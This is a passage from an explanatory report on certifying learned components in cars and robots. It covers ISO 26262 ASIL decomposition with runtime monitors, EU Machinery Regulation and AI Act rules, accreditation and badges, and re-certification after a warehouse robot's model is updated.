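The evidence about data is the largest addition. For a pedestrian detector, the maker would have to show which postures, clothing and lighting the images needed to contain, that the images did contain them, and that the labels were accurate enough. After release, the maker has to keep looking for situations in which the component performs badly. No document in the table gives a miss rate acceptable for every vehicle, so the maker has to derive one from the risk, much as Pai derived a requirement for single images from a limit on missed signs.

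Until the draft third edition of ISO 26262 becomes final, a carmaker using a learned component has to combine the 2018 edition with the other two documents and explain in its assurance case how they fit together.

### Pairing a learned part with a certified monitor

Many makers hope to avoid these difficulties by leaving the learned part uncertified and pairing it with a simple monitor that they can certify, which is a version of the Simplex pattern. ISO 26262 has rules, known as ASIL decomposition, for dividing a safety requirement between two parts.

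| Original rating | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

QM stands for ordinary quality management, with no ASIL. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the ratings of the two parts always add up to the original rating. Engineers write the original rating in brackets after each part's new rating, so an ASIL D requirement might be divided into B(D) and B(D).

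In addition to the condition on the sum, each part must fulfil the original safety requirement by itself, and the two must be independent enough that one cause is unlikely to defeat both. The targets for random hardware failures stay at the original level. If the requirement is divided between a function and the mechanism that monitors it, the monitor should normally receive the higher rating.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, apply decomposition to a learned component. Their framework is called FAME, short for Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. An engineer writes a safety property as a formula, and software turns the formula into a small program that checks the network's inputs and outputs while the vehicle drives. A typical formula is

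G (*C* → F₍₀,Δ*t*₎ *R*)

which means that whenever condition *C* holds, response *R* must follow within the time Δ*t*. Unlike the formula for Safe-ROS, it has a deadline.

They tested the idea on a simulated car with YOLOv4 as the pedestrian detector. The property required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector. In 100 ordinary scenarios, it raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the property in 31 without any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

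Yang and Wang suggest that an AI component with an ASIL D function could be paired with a monitor verified to a lower level, "e.g., ASIL B", but they do not give a rating for the AI component itself. Under ISO 26262, if the monitor is at ASIL B, the maker would have to develop the AI component to ASIL B as well, including traceable and verifiable software requirements, which is the difficulty the monitor was meant to avoid. The AI component could stay at QM only if the monitor met ASIL D.

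Raising the monitor to ASIL D would not be enough in this case, because the monitor cannot fulfil the original requirement alone. It detected one failure, for example, because a pedestrian the system had been tracking disappeared from the detector's output during glare. If the detector never recognises a pedestrian, the monitor has nothing to track. In both failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

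Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". The rule can be checked in the simulator, which has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need a second way of detecting people to check the rule, and the safety claim would then depend on that detector.

A monitor like FAME's is better described as a diagnostic, similar to the self-tests that detect faults in the gate's computer. It can reduce the number of undetected failures, but the experiment shows only roughly by how much. The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99% for its detection rate. Two undetected failures in 100 difficult scenarios would mean one every 5,000 hours for a car that met such a scenario once in 100 hours. The ASIL D target for random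 hardware failures is less than one in 100 million hours. That target does not apply to wrong classifications, but the comparison shows how far this evidence falls short of what ASIL D usually means.

Yang and Wang observed no false alarms in ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one in 28. If each alarm made the car brake hard, false alarms could themselves be a hazard. They acknowledge that they tested only one detector and one type of property, and only in simulation.

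IEC 61508 has a similar rule for combining elements. Two sufficiently independent elements with the same systematic capability (SC) can together count as one grade higher, so two SC 1 elements could serve in a SIL 2 function. If one of the two is a learned model with no systematic capability, the rule doesn't apply and the other element has to reach SC 2 alone. IEC says its 2025 draft of Part 3 clarifies the rules for combining software elements.

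The warehouse robot's 0.5 m stop satisfies the stricter conditions. The scanner, gate and brakes work without the model, so they can meet the full rating on their own and the model needs no rating. Yang and Wang suggest a comparable monitor for industrial robots, which checks that the arm's planned path never enters a defined safety zone. This monitor could also meet the full rating on its own, provided the arm's position and the zone's boundaries come from sources the model cannot affect.

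No such monitor covers a worker who kneels in a bay without logging in, unless the designers fit the light curtain. A second camera would need another learned detector, and pairing the two would not produce a rating because neither detector has one.

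## Who certifies a robot, under what law, and for how long does the result hold?

The warehouse robot can go on sale in the European Union even though its model has no safety rating. For most machines, the maker assesses the machine, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, and no outside body has to examine it. The maker may also show buyers a badge, a test report or a certificate. To judge what any of these is worth, a buyer needs to know who checks its issuer and which part of the robot it covers.

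### Who checks the checker?

| Document | Issuer | Who checks the issuer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | The maker | National authorities, mostly after sale | The whole machine, against every legal requirement that applies to it |
| Badge | The authors of a specification | Nobody, unless the authors arrange it | One version of the software, against one version of a test suite |
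| Test report | A laboratory | An accreditation body, if the laboratory has accreditation for that test | The item tested, in the configuration and conditions listed |
| Certificate | An accredited certification body | An accreditation body | The named product and version, against a named edition of a standard |
| Assessment required by law | A notified body, which a government has designated for the task | The designating government, often with the help of an accreditation body | The product or part that the law singles out, against the legal requirements |

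An accreditation body assesses whether laboratories and certification bodies are competent, and accreditation bodies in different countries review one another. Each accreditation has a scope, which lists the activities it covers. A laboratory accredited to measure electrical interference may also test neural networks, but its accreditation doesn't cover those results.

The declaration has the widest scope but the weakest independent check, and a certificate has a stronger check but may cover very little. A scope statement for the warehouse robot might read "gate software 4.2, trigger distance 0.5 m, on controller board C". That leaves out the model, the cameras and the arm, and if the owner changes the trigger distance to 0.4 m, the certificate no longer covers the gate. Badges need the most caution. RCAN's "verified" label, for example, has so far gone only to the project's own software.

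### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Machines put on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale, and existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire.

Several of its requirements resemble the warehouse robot's own rules. Loss of the network connection must not create a hazard, the machine must not drop what it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command. Emergency stops may only back up other safeguards, so the emergency stop button can't replace the scanner. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment needed for the tests.

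But the law requires a safe machine, not one that follows its maker's specification. The maker's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse and contact with people who share the machine's space. A maker who knows that 0.5 m is too short for a worker walking towards the robot therefore can't honestly sign the declaration, even if the robot passes every conformance test. Passing RCAN's suite would not help either, because the law presumes that a machine meets its requirements only if it follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, or a specification the European Commission has adopted for the purpose. Even then, the presumption extends only to the requirements the document covers.

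Who has to do the assessment depends on the type of product:

| Type of product | Examples | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I | Most machines | The maker |
| Annex I, Part B | Devices that detect people; logic units for safety functions | The maker, if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the relevant requirements and the maker follows them; otherwise a notified body |
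| Annex I, Part A | Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | A notified body |

A notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check each unit. The body's identification number then appears next to the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* counts six categories that require this outside assessment. Most are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts.

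A supplier who sells the warehouse gate separately is selling a logic unit, which belongs in Part B. If the robot's maker builds the gate as part of the robot, the robot seems to stay off the list altogether. The model doesn't change this, because it only moves totes and performs no safety function.

But if the designers use the camera model to stop the arm when it detects a worker kneeling in a bay, it becomes part of the kind of built-in system that Part A includes. A notified body would then have to assess that system, though not the rest of the robot. This gives makers an incentive to claim that the model has no safety role, because they then avoid the outside assessment even if the worker's safety depends on the model anyway.

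The regulation's list of definitions omits "self-evolving". The warehouse model learns before release and then stays fixed until the next version, so a maker could argue that it does not evolve by itself. An assessor could reply that any behaviour acquired through training counts. The European Union's criteria for adding products to Part A partly support this broader reading. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both problems also affect fixed neural networks. A maker who relies on the narrower reading should discuss it with a notified body or a national authority before the robot goes on sale.

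Machines that evolve and have some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The control system must be able to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep each record for a year.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added to the duties that the machinery rules place on some makers. It classed AI as high-risk if the AI was a safety component of a listed product, or was itself such a product, and the product needed third-party assessment. The AI's maker would then have had to meet requirements for risk management, training data, records, human oversight and accuracy.

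The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machines, including the classification rule and an article on testing in real-world conditions. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, makers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

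The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties also start for AI in products that remain fully under the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, but that will be true only if the new requirements are similarly strong. From January 2027, makers may have only the Machinery Regulation's short provisions on self-evolving systems to work with for about 18 months. Until the new requirements apply, makers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act, once these are available, to show that high-risk AI meets the machinery requirements.

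The amendments also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union explains that this excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, which seems to describe a model that moves totes. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a model that can swing an arm into a worker arguably fits. The question may not matter much for the warehouse robot, because under the Act's 2024 test, AI in a machine that its maker may assess alone is not high-risk.

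### Robot standards

ISO published new editions of the main industrial robot standards, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, in 2025. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, point out that the standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises that it should refuse an instruction. A maker could therefore follow both and still have no standard for testing the warehouse robot's escalation rules.

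ISO plans to publish ISO 25785-1, its standard for robots that have to balance, in 2028, and China's standard of August 2026 is still a draft. Until a standard for balancing robots exists, the maker of a humanoid has to argue directly that the robot meets the legal requirements. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors after a stop, but it allows a stop under power for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Under these rules, a humanoid that would fall without power could lawfully remain standing after a stop, but its maker would still need the evidence missing from the Siemens cell, that the balancing software works.

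### Halos and the TÜV SÜD partnership

Companies are beginning to offer assessments for robots with learned components, and some also sell the technology that such robots use. NVIDIA sells IGX Thor, a computer for robots, and Halos OS, safety software that runs on it. It also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects systems that may use these products. The lab has 43 members: 23 in robotics, 16 in autonomous vehicles and four in both. NVIDIA says it also helps write the standards for judging such systems, by convening the work on IEC 61508 and TS 22440 and contributing to ISO 25785-1.

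The inspections still have some value because ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the lab's programme, so somebody outside NVIDIA checks how it works. A buyer should still ask for the scope of that accreditation and how the lab keeps its inspectors independent of NVIDIA's sales staff. Membership in the lab also doesn't show that a robot has passed an inspection. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is joining the lab and building NVIDIA's platform into its system for detecting people, but NVIDIA reported no inspection of Digit in its announcement.

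NVIDIA also makes different safety claims for different parts of the platform. IGX Thor contains a "safety island", a small processor separate from the main one, which NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3, a rating that covers only the hardware. NVIDIA says the robotics middleware in Halos OS is not yet available for safety applications.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced a partnership with QuantPi in October 2026. QuantPi sells a platform that tests AI systems and reports their performance with confidence limits. The platform needs no access to a model's parameters or training data, so a robot maker could have a model tested without revealing how it works.

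Confidence limits improve on a bare benchmark score, but they don't cover situations the tests left out. An assurance case under ISO/PAS 8800 would also need to cover whether the training images included kneeling workers and whether the labels were correct. Testing from outside can't show either, so an assessor needs information from the maker.

QuantPi's quality system is "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which does not mean it is accredited. Its chief executive says a notified body has formally recognised QuantPi's evidence, but TÜV SÜD's own representative speaks more cautiously of a path towards "future certification and conformity assessment". Both companies hope to sell more assessments, and both belong to NVIDIA's Halos ecosystem. The announcement contains no test results, so readers cannot tell from it how well the method would find a dangerous weakness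 in a robot.

### What a conformity record leaves out

A company can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the company's policies and procedures. It does not show that any particular robot is safe, although a buyer could easily read it that way.

CEDAR-42001, which Surve and colleagues published in June 2026, adds information that an ordinary audit record lacks. They divide the standard into 159 questions. For each one, the auditor's usual finding stays in the record, and the method adds four things:

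- the part of the system concerned, such as perception, communication or human supervision
- how mature the practice is
- how mature it should be, given the risk
- what to do next

In a CEDAR maturity assessment, the assessor gives each practice five scores from 0 to 4, including one for monitoring and one for coordination between parts of the system. Suppose the warehouse robot's maker has a written procedure for testing new models but never checks how they perform in use. An audit might find that the procedure meets the requirement, but a CEDAR assessment would show a low monitoring score and recommend action.

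The main demonstration uses Meridian Robotics, an invented maker of mobile robots whose documents Surve and colleagues wrote. Meridian has measured its robots' stopping distances and has an independent emergency stop, but it doesn't monitor its AI models once they are in use. The scope of its management system also excludes the fleet's communication network, which carries stop commands. A certificate with the same scope would not cover a failure to deliver those commands.

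Of the 159 findings, 143 (90%) met the standard. Only 49 of those 143 (34%) had what Surve and colleagues call high assurance, an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. With other reasonable cut-offs and ways of combining the scores, that share ranged from 22% to 46%.

These percentages describe an invented company and should not be applied to real ones. Its documents combined strong safety engineering with weak management of AI by design, so some gap was bound to appear. The result shows that the method can record such a gap, but not how common gaps are. Surve and colleagues did not test whether different assessors would give the same scores. When they applied the method to the Cruise collision, public records answered only 51 of its questions, and 50 of those answers showed a failure to meet the standard. They acknowledge that this is partly to be expected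 from reports about an accident.

Most of the questions also concern management. In Meridian's case, 127 of the 159 findings related to governance and only 32 to a technical part of the system. CEDAR can help an auditor decide where to send engineers, who still have to test the robot.

### Permission for one robot at one site

Eide and Holt start from a different problem, which is that a robot may be able to do a task without being permitted to do it in a particular place. Their proposal, Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC), separates three decisions:

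| Decision | Proposed method | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respect physical safety limits? | ASIMOV-Agentic, a set of tests from Google DeepMind | The AI developer or a group that runs benchmarks |
| Is the complete robot competent in its field? | CRAB, which scores eight abilities | An independent review body |
| May this robot do this task at this site? | LEA, which issues and withdraws permissions | The site's operator and a named responsible person |

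A permission under LEA applies to one robot, one type of task and one site. The warehouse robot might have permission to carry totes alone in a closed aisle but need supervision when it reaches into a bay. Experience in a warehouse would not count towards permission to work in a care home. A permission starts as provisional, and the robot has to earn full status through supervised work. If its performance later falls below the required level, the permission lapses automatically and the robot drops to a lower level of autonomy.

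CRAB reports a score for each ability because a robot with a good average can still be weak in one of them. In an invented example, a care robot averages 857 but scores only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750, so it receives a conditional result and has to work under closer supervision.

For limited independent work near people in a care home, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Meeting this standard is weak evidence that a robot's true rate is that low. With one intervention in 400 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the permitted rate. Even with no interventions, it would take 1,200 hours to show that the rate is below 0.25. The 400 hours are still useful as a minimum period of supervision,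 and Eide and Holt describe their figures as unvalidated proposals.

Their evidence that current models need further checks comes from an earlier version of the ASIMOV tests. Every major model tested, including GPT-5, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine a robot's physical limits with images and physics. Those models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The result supports checking the complete robot as well as the model, but it doesn't show that CRAB or LEA would prevent accidents. There are no deployment results for ARC as a whole. Both authors work for Wybe Labs, which wrote CRAB and LEA, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They invite comments on LEA until 30 November 2026.

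The separation is useful even without Wybe Labs' thresholds. A maker can test the model and the robot before sale but can't know which bays have poor lighting or how busy the operator will be. The site's owner knows both and should have to approve the robot's use there.

### From version 12 to version 13

Suppose the warehouse robot's maker retrains the model to handle a new kind of tote and releases version 13, but doesn't change the gate's code. Some of the old evidence still applies, but some describes a model the robot no longer uses.

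| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Complete test of the gate's logic | Valid if the gate's code and settings are identical |
| Search for other paths to the motors | Valid if the update adds no programs, connections or permissions |
| PFH of the scanner, gate and brakes | Valid, because the calculation assumed that every gate failure would matter |
| Measured stopping distances | Valid if the top speed, the heaviest load and the brakes are unchanged |
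| Tests of the whole robot against its four rules | Repeat, which takes an afternoon |
| Detection rate for people in shelf bays | Redo, with 299 encounters over about 50 hours |
| Miss rate of the confidence rule, and the operator's error rate | Redo |

Even though the gate is unchanged, it needs to be checked for compatibility with the new version's commands. If version 12 gave arm movements relative to the robot's base and version 13 gives them relative to its hand, the gate could calculate the wrong position and treat a reach into an occupied bay as an ordinary command. The complete test of the gate's logic would miss this error because it starts after the position is calculated, but the tests of the whole robot would probably reveal it.

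Under EU law, the maker normally decides which evidence to renew. It must keep its robots in conformity as the design changes and keep the declaration up to date. If the model has a safety role that required a notified body's approval, the maker will normally have to report any change that could affect conformity, and the notified body decides whether its certificate still applies. A certification body would do the same for a voluntary certificate. Under ARC, the site's operator would also have to decide whether the robot may keep its permission. ARC allows robots that receive planned, tested updates to operate at higher levels of autonomy than robots that learn on site.

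A warehouse owner who retrains the model without the maker's involvement becomes the legal manufacturer if the retraining is a "substantial modification". To qualify, the change must be one the maker did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also make certain further protection necessary, such as a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system.

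If the owner's version reaches further into the bays and the robot now needs a light curtain connected to the gate, the change meets all of these conditions, and the owner must assess the robot and sign a new declaration. If a lower speed limit is enough to control the added risk, the change probably isn't a substantial modification, even though the robot has become more dangerous. The owner is the first to judge which case applies and has a financial reason to decide that the modification isn't substantial. A distributor that did the same retraining would face a stricter test, because it becomes the manufacturer as soon as a modification *might* affect compliance.

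An update is not a substantial modification if the maker planned for it by describing it in the original technical documentation and assessing its risks. A description such as "the model may change" is too vague to assess. A useful plan would fix the top speed, the arm's reach, the command format and the tests each version must pass before release.

The Machinery Regulation also requires a log of each version of the safety software for five years after its upload. At one release every three months, that is 20 versions. The driving model may not count as safety software, but the maker should log it too, since an investigator would need to know which version moved the arm. The maker should also keep version 12 ready to reinstall in case version 13 fails its detection tests. The evidence for version 12 will then apply again, as long as the gate, the robot and the warehouse have not changed.
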